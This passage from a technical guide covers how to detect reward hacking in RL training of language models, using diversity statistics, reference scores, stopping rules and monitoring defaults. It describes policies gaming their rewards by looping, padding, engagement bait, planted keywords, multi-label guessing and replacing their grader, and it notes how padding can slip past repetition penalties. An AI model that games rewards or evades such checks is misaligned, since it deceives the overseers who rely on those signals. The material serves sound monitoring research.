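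To track the problem, Zhang and colleagues used a "repeat score", the larger of 1 − distinct-2 and 1 − distinct-3, after removing code and formulas from the text. This score always equals 1 − distinct-2, where distinct-2 is the unique bigram ratio. Whenever a sequence of three words recurs, both word pairs inside it recur too, so the share of repeated pairs is at least as high as the share of repeated triples.

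In the PRM and PQM runs, the repeat score, which is one minus the ratio of distinct word pairs to all word pairs, came close to its maximum of 1. One response set up a problem about an arithmetic sequence correctly, got the last multiplication wrong, and then wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over. Another started on a counting problem, drifted to a question about a function that wasn't in the prompt, and kept repeating that question. A long loop like this produces a high score even if the rest of the response is varied. For example, if 400 words of working contain 339 distinct pairs out of 399, the ratio is 0.85. If the policy then repeats a six-word line 600 times, it adds 3,600 words but only seven new distinct pairs. The ratio drops to 346/3,999, or 0.09, and the repeat score rises to 0.91.

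It's less clear that the repeat score would have given an early warning. Zhang and colleagues describe the repetition and the loss of accuracy as parts of one change, without saying which began first. They say that accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, collapsed early, but the size of the drop is uncertain too. They report MATH500 scores of 71.6% for PRM and 72.0% for PQM, compared with 77.8% for their own method. A policy that mostly repeated itself could hardly score 71%, so these figures probably come from checkpoints before the worst of the collapse.

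A reward can also encourage padding by making wrong answers less costly when they are long. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics with a program that checked the final answer. They wanted the policy to think for longer about problems it couldn't yet solve, so they made the reward depend on the response length $L$:

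$$R(L) = r_{\max} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_{\max})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_{\max}$ is the value it approaches at the length limit $L_{\max}$. As length increases, the reward falls from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response that reaches the limit without finishing gets −10.

| Length, as a share of the limit | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
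|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 3/4 | 1.15 | −1.46 |

Padding a response from a quarter of the length limit to three quarters raises the reward by 7.07 if the answer is wrong and lowers it by 0.71 if it is right. If padding doesn't change the probability $p$ of a correct answer, it raises the expected reward when $7.07(1-p) > 0.71p$, or when $p$ is below about 91%. The expected gain is largest on problems the policy almost never solves.

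With enough training, the policy lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. Yeo and colleagues found that this got worse when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic. The word "alternatively", which they counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent. They don't report whether the repetition began before or after benchmark scores fell.

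Story writing gives a milder example. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction against a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against its starting model, judged by GPT-5.2, stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The policy still won 57.5% of comparisons, so its stories had not become worse than the starting model's. On a second benchmark, its win rate was 61.1% according to GPT-5.2 but only 51.7% according to Claude 4.5 Opus, so even the early gain is uncertain.

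Policy entropy fell to 73% of its initial value in this run. The stories repeated more n-grams, and a few contained stray non-English words. But Motwani and colleagues describe the fall in entropy as steady, so it presumably began while the stories were still improving, and it has no turning point to mark when they stopped.

Training on one rubric criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, produced a clearer turning point. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their win rate on overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined, which revealed the problem.

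### Exploits that leave the ratio unchanged or raise it

Many exploits don't involve repetition. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained chat models against a reward model of human preferences, some with a reasoning stage before the answer and some without. They tested both types for reward hacking, partly with a reward they had deliberately made easy to exploit. The models without reasoning exploited surface features such as bullet lists, while those with reasoning were subtler and used engagement bait, text designed to keep the user interested. A closing question about the user's holiday and one about the user's essay may share few word pairs, so this kind of bait need not lower either the per-response ratio or the pooled one.

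Even an exploit that repeats one word may not lower the ratio. For example, a scorer might have a planted flaw that gives a bonus for every use of "absolutely", and a 200-word answer might contain 120 different words and 179 different word pairs.

| Version of the answer | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without "absolutely" | 120/200 = 0.600 | 179/199 = 0.899 |
| Ten uses, each between different words | 121/210 = 0.576 | 189/209 = 0.904 |
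| Ten uses in a row at the end | 121/210 = 0.576 | 181/209 = 0.866 |

When the policy scatters the word through the answer, each use replaces one existing pair with two new ones, so distinct-2 rises slightly while distinct-1 falls. Distinct-2 falls only when the policy uses the word ten times in a row, and then by less than 0.04. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 also had opposite signs in Abahana's warning model, though overlap between the measures may explain that.

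In Baldo and colleagues' run, the word "galactic" spread to almost every story. This is a real example of such an exploit, and it has almost no effect on the ratio. A better way to find such habits is to count how many responses contain each word and compare the counts with the starting model's. If "galactic" appears in 2 of 300 stories before training and 290 of 300 afterwards, it will be near the top of a list sorted by change, without anyone having to guess the word beforehand. A person still has to read the list, because a harmless new format also introduces words that appear in every response.

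Some exploits make the text look more varied. Suppose the task is to name the emotion in a message, and the scorer gives full credit if the right label appears anywhere in the answer. A policy could answer "sad, unhappy, gloomy, miserable, sorrowful, upset, hurt, lonely". No word repeats, so the unique bigram ratio is 1, and the list is more likely to include the right label than a single guess. But at most one of the eight labels matches the answer key, so a reference score that deducts marks for wrong labels would fall, while every diversity statistic based on counting words would indicate high diversity.

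Reward hacking can also shorten responses, which makes it harder to detect with these statistics. Zhang and colleagues ran three more experiments in which they changed only the form of the reward. Two used the logarithms of the PRM and PQM scores, and the third removed the logarithm from their own method. All three policies hacked the reward quickly, but this time the responses became much shorter. Each policy scored 71.4% on MATH500. With a logarithmic reward, every step receives a negative reward, so a policy can increase its total reward by leaving steps out. That doesn't explain the third run, where every step received a positive reward. Short texts usually have a high unique bigram ratio, so a team waiting for diversity to fall could easily have missed the hacking in these runs.

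In coding tasks, an exploit may take up only a few lines of an otherwise ordinary program. For example, a policy can replace the function that grades it, as in the experiments by Wong and colleagues.

### Lower diversity in runs that improve

Diversity can also fall because the policy has learned something useful. A model might start out answering some problems in prose and others with code, and get half of them right. If training teaches it to set out every solution in the same four steps and it now gets 80% right, its answers will share more phrases even though it isn't exploiting anything. Kirk and colleagues' largest policy is an extreme example, since its summaries of a given post became nearly identical but scored better.

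Motwani and colleagues' comparison of rewards shows how hard it is to tell which changes in diversity point to reward hacking. Besides the fixed rubric with absolute scores, they tried a fixed rubric with pairwise comparisons, in which the judge chooses the better of two stories. Their full method also used comparisons but introduced the rubric's criteria one at a time.

| Training reward | Entropy, relative to the start | Win rate against the starting model | Score on a second writing benchmark |
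|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 0.73 | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 0.83 | 69.6% | 82.0 |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparisons | 0.93 | 73.9% | 80.9 |

The starting model scored 77.0 on the second benchmark. Motwani and colleagues call the fall in entropy to 0.83 within 300 steps a rapid entropy collapse. But that policy beat its starting model in 69.6% of comparisons and had the best score of the three on the first benchmark. A team that treated a 17% loss of entropy as proof of reward hacking would have rejected a good policy. The win rates rise with entropy, but the other scores don't, and three settings are too few to separate an acceptable loss from a harmful one.

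A change in response length can cause a similar false alarm. Yeo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly, without first fine-tuning it on long solutions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%. Its responses became shorter and then longer again, though never longer than the original model's. That alone would probably have made the raw unique bigram ratio rise and then fall, while accuracy rose steadily. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model fell as the responses grew, so Yeo and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was pulling the policy back towards its original, longer style. One of Bhaskar and colleagues' models also wrote longer and longer answers during training, while its score on a chat benchmark that runs from −100 to 100 improved from −88.2 to 7.2.

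A drop in both the ratio and quality doesn't prove reward hacking either. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, two of Yeo and colleagues' policies kept lengthening their reasoning until many responses exceeded the length limit and accuracy fell almost to zero. The training reward also fell, so this was optimisation collapse rather than reward hacking.

The frequency of careful-reasoning expressions, such as "let's check" and "rethink", is not a reliable second signal, because it can stay nearly flat in both hacked and successful runs. Zhang and colleagues found that the count per 1,000 tokens rose along with accuracy under their own method but grew little or not at all in the hacked PRM and PQM runs. However, in Yeo and colleagues' successful run, which started from the same Qwen model, such expressions did not become noticeably more common.

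### Repetition that training removes

Sometimes the starting model is more repetitive than the trained one, as the Olmo 3 base model may have been on story prompts. In a task with a checkable answer, a response that loops until it hits the length limit gets no reward because it never reaches an answer, so RL strongly selects against looping. The resulting drop in repetition and rise in accuracy are both improvements.

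Looping responses can make the starting model a misleading baseline for diversity. If 30% of its responses loop and have a unique bigram ratio of 0.05, while the rest have a ratio of 0.85, the mean ratio is 0.61.

| Stage | Share of responses that loop | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 0.61 |
| After training removes the loops | 0% | 0.85 |
| After a new exploit brings some back | 20% | 0.69 |

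A team that compares the last stage only with the starting model will conclude that diversity has improved, although one in five responses now loops. It should also compare each checkpoint with recent ones, and record the share of responses that loop as well as the mean, because a few badly broken responses can produce the same mean as a slight increase in repetition across all responses.

### Why diversity and reward hacking can change separately

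Motwani and colleagues give a formula that helps explain these mixed results. It applies when the reward comes from a judge that compares pairs of responses. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true quality between two responses to the same prompt, and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better one. The average gain in quality from letting the judge choose between two responses, instead of taking one at random, is

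$$\text{Gap} = \mu\,\nu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big], \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big]}.$$

The factor $\mu$ measures how much the policy's responses differ in quality. The factor $\nu$ measures how much better than chance the judge is at ranking them, giving more weight to pairs that differ a lot. For a small, idealised training step of size $\beta$, the policy's average quality changes by about $\beta/2$ times the gap.

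| Situation | $\mu$ | Judge prefers the better response | $\nu$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied responses, useful judge | 0.20 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Half the variety, same judge | 0.10 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Varied responses, misled judge | 0.20 | 40% | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Halving the variety slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. A judge that prefers the worse response more often than not makes the policy worse, even if the responses stay as varied as before. Reward hacking mainly concerns $\nu$, while a diversity statistic is at best a poor guide to $\mu$. Because $\mu$ measures differences in quality and not in wording, ten equally good answers in ten different styles have a $\mu$ of zero.

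The formula also suggests a direct test. The team can take pairs of current rollouts, have a held-out grader pick the better response in each pair, and record how often the training scorer agrees. If agreement drops from 70% to 50% over the run, the training scorer is now no better than chance at picking the response the held-out grader prefers. The test also works for scorers that give absolute scores, since the team can compare the two scores, but the formula for the training step then no longer applies exactly.

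### When the repetition statistic joins the reward

A team that finds repetition in its rollouts will probably want to penalise it. Yeo and colleagues did this with the following procedure:

1. Read through the response and keep a list of every sequence of 40 consecutive tokens.
2. If a sequence is already on the list, give each of its 40 tokens a reward of −0.05.
3. If repeated sequences overlap, penalise each token only once.

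For example, if the policy writes a ten-token line ten times in a row, every sequence starting at token 11 or later repeats an earlier one. The penalty therefore applies to tokens 11 to 100 and totals 90 × −0.05 = −4.5.

Yeo and colleagues compared two runs with the same length-dependent reward, one with the repetition penalty and one without. The penalised policy did better on the benchmarks and used shorter reasoning. The penalty worked best when it fell mainly on the tokens close to the repetition. They concentrated it there by multiplying it by a discount factor for every token between the choice and the repetition. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its value, so a loop at the end of a response does little to penalise the policy's sound work at the beginning.

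| Discount factor for the penalty | Largest total penalty on one token | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | about 717 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

The second column is calculated from the penalty size and the limit of 14,336 tokens per response. The benchmark scores are percentages. A factor of 0.999 was best on three of the four benchmarks, though by small margins. Discounting doesn't always help. When Yeo and colleagues also applied a factor of 0.99 to the reward for correct answers, the MATH-500 score fell to 47.9%, below its starting value.

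The penalty didn't remove the reason for padding. When training accuracy was low, the policy reportedly padded more and a stronger penalty was necessary. One possible explanation is that a very long loop could still gain more reward than it lost. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty on the token that begins a loop can't exceed 5, but padding a wrong answer from a quarter of the limit to three quarters raises the reward by 7.07.

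Once the reward penalizes repeated 40-token sequences, counting them becomes a poor way to detect padding. The policy now has a direct incentive to keep the count low, and it can do that by padding differently. For example, it could repeat a 20-word line but change a number each time, from "now check case 17" to "now check case 18". Every 40-token sequence would then contain a number that makes it unique, so the penalty would be zero. A low count could therefore mean that the policy has stopped padding or that it has found a kind of padding the penalty doesn't cover.

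The unique bigram ratio would still reveal this trick. Only the two bigrams containing the number are new among the 20 in each new line, so the ratio of a long response falls towards 0.10. But if the team also adds this ratio to the reward, the policy can raise it with synonyms or irrelevant detail, and it stops being a useful warning too. A team that penalises repetition should therefore keep at least one other diversity measure out of the reward. It can still log the penalised count to check that the penalty works, but it needs the reference score to find out whether the answers have improved.

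### Telling the cases apart

The reference score does most of the work in separating these cases. The other checks help to identify what the policy is doing.

| Case | Diversity | Example | Second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking with repetition | falls | loops under process rewards | The reference score stalls or falls while the training reward rises, and the highest-reward responses contain padding |
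| Reward hacking without lower diversity | steady or rises | "galactic" in almost every story | The reference score stalls or falls, and a count of exploits or of newly common words shows the method |
| Lower diversity without reward hacking | falls | correct answers settling into one format | The reference score holds or rises, and the training scorer still agrees with a held-out grader |
| Repetition that training removes | low at first, then rises | a base model that stops looping | The reference score rises as fewer responses loop to the length limit |

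## Setting thresholds, evaluation intervals and stopping rules

No published study appears to have validated a universal cut-off for the unique bigram ratio, and there is little reason to expect one. The ratio depends on the tokeniser, the text length and which responses are pooled, and healthy runs differ widely in how much diversity they lose.

Practitioners suggest limits for other statistics. For example, von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, recommends investigating if average response length moves more than 30% from its value before RL, or its variance more than 50%. This rule of thumb has no published error rates, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses kept getting longer as its accuracy rose, would almost certainly have broken it. A team therefore has to work out limits from its own model and runs.

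### Calibrating a diversity alarm

The place to start is how much the ratio varies when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test: compare two independent samples from the same model, and any difference is noise. Kaplan used it to measure changes in traits such as self-interest after fine-tuning, but it works for any statistic computed from sampled text. For the bigram ratio, the steps are:

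1. Fix the prompts, the sampling settings, the number of responses and the length at which to cut them.
2. Run the starting model on all the prompts ten times, with a different random seed each time.
3. Compute the ratio for each repeat, then the mean and standard deviation of the ten ratios.
4. Set the alarm a chosen number of standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose the ten pooled ratios are 0.612, 0.618, 0.609, 0.615, 0.621, 0.611, 0.616, 0.608, 0.619 and 0.611 (invented numbers). Their mean is 0.614 and their standard deviation is 0.0044, so an alarm set three standard deviations below the mean goes off at about 0.601.

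The right number of standard deviations depends on how often the team checks. If the noise is roughly normal, an unchanged policy falls more than two standard deviations below the mean in 2.3% of checks. Over 30 evaluations, that gives a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. A limit of three standard deviations lowers the chance to 4%. A team that watched five independent statistics at two standard deviations would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm over the same 30 evaluations.

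Ten repeats also give only a rough estimate of the spread. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.0031 to 0.0081. If the true value is 0.0081, the alarm at 0.601 is only 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, and an unchanged policy would trigger it in 5% of checks. Extra repeats take little work because nobody has to grade the responses.

An alarm set this way detects that the policy's text has changed, which is almost certain to happen during RL. To tell whether the change is unusual, the team needs the ratios from earlier healthy runs on the same task. If five runs that improved the reference score ended at 0.56, 0.57, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60, all five would have crossed the 0.601 limit. A limit at the lowest of them, 0.56, is more useful, but it would still flag about one healthy run in six, because a sixth run is as likely as any of the others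 to be the lowest. Without earlier runs, a team can only treat a crossed limit as a reason to check the other signals.

### How precise a reference score is

The reference score has sampling error too. If a policy passes a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a 50% pass rate on 200 prompts, that is

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. If two checkpoints answered different sets of 200 prompts, the error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 5.0 points. The score would have to fall by about 10 points before the team could rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

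Using the same prompts for both checkpoints reduces this error, because a hard prompt lowers both scores and drops out of the difference. With $R$ prompts going from fail to pass and $G$ going from pass to fail, the error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(R+G) - \frac{(R-G)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the earlier checkpoint passes 100 of 200 prompts and the later one passes 88, with 12 recoveries and 24 regressions. The pass rate has fallen by 6 points, about twice the paired standard error of 3.0 points. Without pairing, the same fall would be only 1.2 times its standard error. For graded scores, the paired standard error is the standard deviation of the per-prompt score differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts.

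In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the gain from sampling each of HumanEval's 164 coding problems many times and using its mean score.

| Comparison of two models | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference that reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems | 6% | 11% |
| Different problems, with averaging | 4% | 8% |
| Same problems | 4% | 8% |
| Same problems, with averaging | 1–2% | 2–4% |

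Evaluations can also average results over neighbouring checkpoints. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. With paired tasks, the difference between the runs was 1.7 times its error. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised that ratio to 3.5. This method suits comparing two runs better than it suits a stopping rule, because it also makes a decline visible later.

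Across many evaluations and model pairs, Wang found that the error of the paired difference between two models' scores is about as large as the error of a single score. By that rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point fall requires about 780 prompts. With 200 prompts, a team would miss most falls of that size. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes this kind of calculation and corrections for multiple comparisons.

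Sampling several responses per prompt reduces the error less than sampling the same number of responses from different prompts. With four responses to each of 200 prompts, the error would be 1.8 points if all 800 scores were independent, but it is 2.8 points if the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5. To account for this, *evalci* resamples whole prompts instead of single responses when estimating the error, and Kaplan treats paraphrases of one question the same way. Kaplan also cites Messing's estimate that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

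A smooth training curve can give false confidence for a related reason. Every point comes from the same prompts, so the jitter reflects only the randomness of the policy's answers. Wang points out that the curve leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

### Stopping after consecutive declines

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for platforms where many customers fine-tune models on shared hardware. The platform stops a job when the reference score is lower than the previous one at $k$ evaluations in a row, and it keeps the best checkpoint.

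Tests of the rule used simulated training curves, not real training runs. Each simulation had 200 fine-tuning jobs, about 80% of them RL. In 60% of the RL jobs, the reference score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other RL jobs, it rose with some noise until the end. The platform evaluated each RL job after every 15% of its training.

| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
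|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row (EvalStop, $k=2$) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RL job at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The false-alarm rates in the table look too low, evidently because the calculation also counts jobs that weren't RL. A rule that stops every RL job has a false-alarm rate of 100% among healthy RL jobs, but the table lists 64.5%. EvalStop stopped 93 jobs on average with a precision of 98.3%, so between one and two of those were healthy. Its false-alarm rate among the roughly 69 healthy RL jobs is therefore about 2.3%, which is still low.

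A stopping rule can have high recall and still trigger too late. If a run peaks at 75% of training, only one scheduled evaluation remains before the end, at 90%, so the second decline that the rule requires can appear only in an evaluation of the finished model.

With $k = 1$, the rule stopped 127 jobs (one caption gives 160). Only about 92 jobs were hacked, so at least 35 of the stopped jobs were healthy. With $k = 3$ it stopped 57 jobs, and with $k = 4$ only two, because few jobs had enough evaluations left after the peak.

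Noise in the reference score weakens the rule steadily:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

A pass rate on 200 prompts has an error of at most 0.035, which would fall between the second and third rows. But the simulated declines are large. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score fell by only 0.019 between steps 350 and 450, about a fifth of the smallest simulated decline. Noise that hardly matters in the simulation could easily hide a decline that small.

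More frequent evaluation saved more of the planned computing time:

| Evaluation interval, share of training | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that frequent evaluation can save more compute than it uses. That may be right, but they don't report false-alarm rates for the different intervals. At 5%, the stopping rule has about three times as many chances to fire as at 15%, and the true score changes less between evaluations while the noise stays the same. So some of the compute saved at 5% may come from stopping healthy runs. They say the main missing test is a replay on real training logs, and warn that noise that carries over from one evaluation to the next would probably raise the false-alarm rate.

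### Declines that happen by chance

The healthy curves in this simulation never level off before the end, as real ones often do. Suppose the true score is flat and each evaluation adds independent noise. A series of $k$ declines involves $k+1$ scores. All $(k+1)!$ orders of those scores are equally likely, and only one of them falls at every step, so the probability of $k$ straight declines is

$$\frac{1}{(k+1)!}.$$

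For $k = 2$, that is 1 in 6. This is the probability for one particular set of three evaluations, and a run has many such sets. Counting the orders of all the scores in a run gives the chance that the rule fires at least once:

| $k$ | One set of $k+1$ evaluations | 6 evaluations | 10 evaluations | 20 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 52% | 77% | 97% |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 11% | 23% | 47% |
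| 4 | 1 in 120 | 1.5% | 4% | 11% |

On a perfectly flat curve, even tiny fluctuations produce declines, so reducing the noise with a larger evaluation set doesn't help.

This weakness is hard to see while scores are rising. If the true score rises by 0.05 between evaluations and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, the chance of two straight declines in a given set of three consecutive scores is only about 0.1%, compared with 17% on a flat curve. EvalStop's low false-alarm rate therefore depends on its healthy runs continuing to improve.

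Mistaking a flat run for reward hacking does little harm if the team only stops the run, since it wasn't improving, but more if the team then rewrites a sound reward. Zhang, Sun and colleagues chose the rule for its simplicity, and it stays mostly simple if the team also requires the total fall over the $k$ declines to exceed twice its paired error. The team should then sample both checkpoints again to check that the fall is still there, because the rule selects moments when the scores happened to fall, which is when noise is most likely to have exaggerated the decline.

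### The defaults of one monitoring tool

rlwatch's *Detectors* documents an open-source monitor for PPO and GRPO runs. Its default limits are an example of current practice, and they come without evidence of accuracy.

| What it watches | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy | below 1.0 for 50 steps in a row |
| KL divergence | more than 3 standard deviations above its recent average |
| Reward variance | more than 3 times its baseline |
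| Shape of the reward distribution | a statistical test finds more than one cluster ($p < 0.05$) |
| Average reward | moves in one direction for 50 steps, by more than 0.1 in total |
| Spread of the advantages (rewards relative to expectation) | more than 3 times its recent average |
| Gradient norm (size of the update signal) | more than 3 standard deviations above its baseline |
| Training loss | not a finite number |

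Each of these detectors ignores a warm-up period at the start of the run, and by default the same alarm can't repeat within 100 steps. The entropy detector first warns after 25 steps, half its full count. According to rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, the variance detector takes its baseline from the first 20 steps after warm-up and raises a more serious alarm at six times that baseline. None of these detectors measures repeated phrases.

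Some of these defaults would raise false alarms on ordinary runs. A policy that gives its likeliest next token a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so a model that is usually this certain would trigger the entropy alarm without having changed. Under a pass/fail reward with pass rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. If the pass rate climbs from 5% to 50%, the variance rises more than fivefold, from 0.0475 to 0.25, and the detector would report possible reward hacking when the model is only learning the task. If every rollout then adopts the same successful exploit, the variance drops to zero and the alarm does not trigger. The cluster test can also raise false alarms, since pass/fail rewards always form two clusters. rlwatch does advise raising the variance limit for such rewards.

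The choice of baseline matters just as much. By default, the KL detector compares each value with a moving average of recent ones, which lets slow drift go unnoticed, according to the documentation. If KL climbs at a constant rate, the newest value is always about 1.7 standard deviations above the average of a long window, however steep the climb, so it never reaches the limit of 3. An optional setting freezes the baseline early in the run. The frozen baseline is better for detecting reward hacking, which often builds up gradually.

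### How often to evaluate

The evaluation interval should be much shorter than the time an exploit takes to spread, which varies a lot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted known biases in a judge and found that reward hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six hacked runs, the share of responses showing the exploit rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps.

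Past runs are a limited guide to when hacking will begin. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 RL runs on coding problems and finds that the onset depends on the training settings and chance as well as the starting model's tendency to hack. More rollouts per prompt made hacking begin earlier, and presenting easy problems before hard ones made it worse. The researchers' simulator predicted the onset more accurately than five real runs with the same settings did. Wong and colleagues also saw hacking emerge earlier in some runs than in others, so they judged each countermeasure by the share of seeds that ended up hacking.

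A stopping rule that needs two declines fires about two evaluation intervals after the peak. That delay is 50 steps if evaluations run every 25 steps and 200 steps if they run every 100. The exploit in Wong and colleagues' earlier environment spread to most responses within about 120 steps, so evaluating every 100 steps would have been too slow.

Frequent evaluation is usually affordable. In a run with 512 rollouts per step, like DeepSeek's, 25 steps produce 12,800 rollouts. Generating 300 more for evaluation adds about 2.3% to the cost of generating text, although an expensive judge can cost more than the text itself. If money is short, using a cheap held-out grader every 25 steps and adding the expensive one every 100 steps makes more sense than evaluating rarely.

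### A schedule and a rule that needs two signals

The following schedule is a starting point for a run of several hundred steps.

| When | What to compute |
|---|---|
| Before training | Ten repeats of each diversity statistic on the starting model; the reference score and exploit count of the starting model |
| Every step | Training reward and its spread, response length, share of responses that hit the length limit, entropy, KL divergence from the starting model, known exploits in all training rollouts |
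| Every 20 to 50 steps | Reference score and training scorer's score on the same held-out responses; hidden tests for code; unique bigram ratio within responses and across prompts, at a fixed length; words and phrases that have become more common |
| At each saved checkpoint, every 100 steps or so | Several responses per prompt, for diversity within each prompt; a prompt-by-prompt comparison with an earlier checkpoint; a second held-out grader; 20 or more responses read by a person |
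| Once, after choosing the final checkpoint | Reference score on prompts that played no part in any earlier decision |

If users will be able to turn off a model's step-by-step reasoning, it is worth testing saved checkpoints with reasoning both on and off. The evidence comes from experiments that did not involve RL, in which Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice. With reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful training examples increased, but with reasoning on, they barely changed until that share reached 90%.

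One alarm should start an investigation, and the team should ask for two before it diagnoses reward hacking. A workable rule is:

1. If any single statistic crosses its limit, bring the next full evaluation forward.
2. If the reference score has fallen by more than twice its paired error, and a fresh sample confirms it, pause the run whatever the cause.
3. Treat the case as reward hacking if the reference score has stalled or fallen while the training reward kept rising, and a different kind of evidence agrees. This could be a rising exploit count, diversity outside the range of earlier healthy runs, or a training scorer that agrees less and less often with the held-out grader.

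The two signals need to come from different sources. The unique bigram ratio and the compression ratio both measure repeated wording, so one harmless change in format can trigger both. Entropy and a count of shared phrases make a better pair. *RAGEN-2*, a study of RL-trained agents, finds that entropy can stay stable while the policy settles on templates that hardly depend on the input.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a two-signal rule of its own to date the start of hacking. One signal is the gap between the biased reward and the clean one. The other is the share of the highest-scoring responses that contain the planted exploit. Hacking begins at the first step where both signals, smoothed over five steps, exceed their limits. The researchers repeated this with 12 pairs of limits and took the most common result as the onset.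 (The last column shows the estimates of a detector that did not have access to the clean reward.)

| Planted bias and task | Onset step | Range over the 12 pairs of limits | Log-reading agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, following instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| Certain words, following instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Three-part format, following instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
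| Certain closing phrases, medical | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Friendly tone, medical | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |

For most exploits, the exact limits have little effect on the measured onset. For the format exploit, which spread slowly, changing the limits moved the onset by up to 142 steps. A team can run the same check on its own logs, using the held-out grader in place of the clean reward. If modest changes to the limits move the alarm by hundreds of steps, its timing is unreliable.

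Nobody has measured how often the rule proposed above would be wrong, and a team will need many runs to find out. Ten healthy runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. The limits also need testing on runs that weren't used to choose them, because any limit looks accurate on the runs it was fitted to.

### Reading samples with the help of detectors

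Once two signals agree, someone has to read the responses, and a language model can help by sorting them first. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined parts of eleven public datasets into a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors. They gave 5,021 transcripts to six models that had not been specially trained for the task, and asked for the probability that each transcript showed reward hacking. The table shows results for four of the six models, with a probability above 50% counted as a flag.

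| Detector | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, long tool-use transcripts | Accuracy, other transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked a hacked transcript above a clean one in 96.2% of pairs. Such models are cheap enough for a team to run one on a sample from every checkpoint. But the four strongest detectors with full results caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer of the hacks in transcripts with tool use than in the others, which is worrying for teams that train agents. The two tool-use datasets also differ from the rest in length, task and labelling, so tool use may not be the only reason. Early in training, a larger share of flags will be wrong than on this benchmark,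 because hacks make up a far smaller share of the rollouts.

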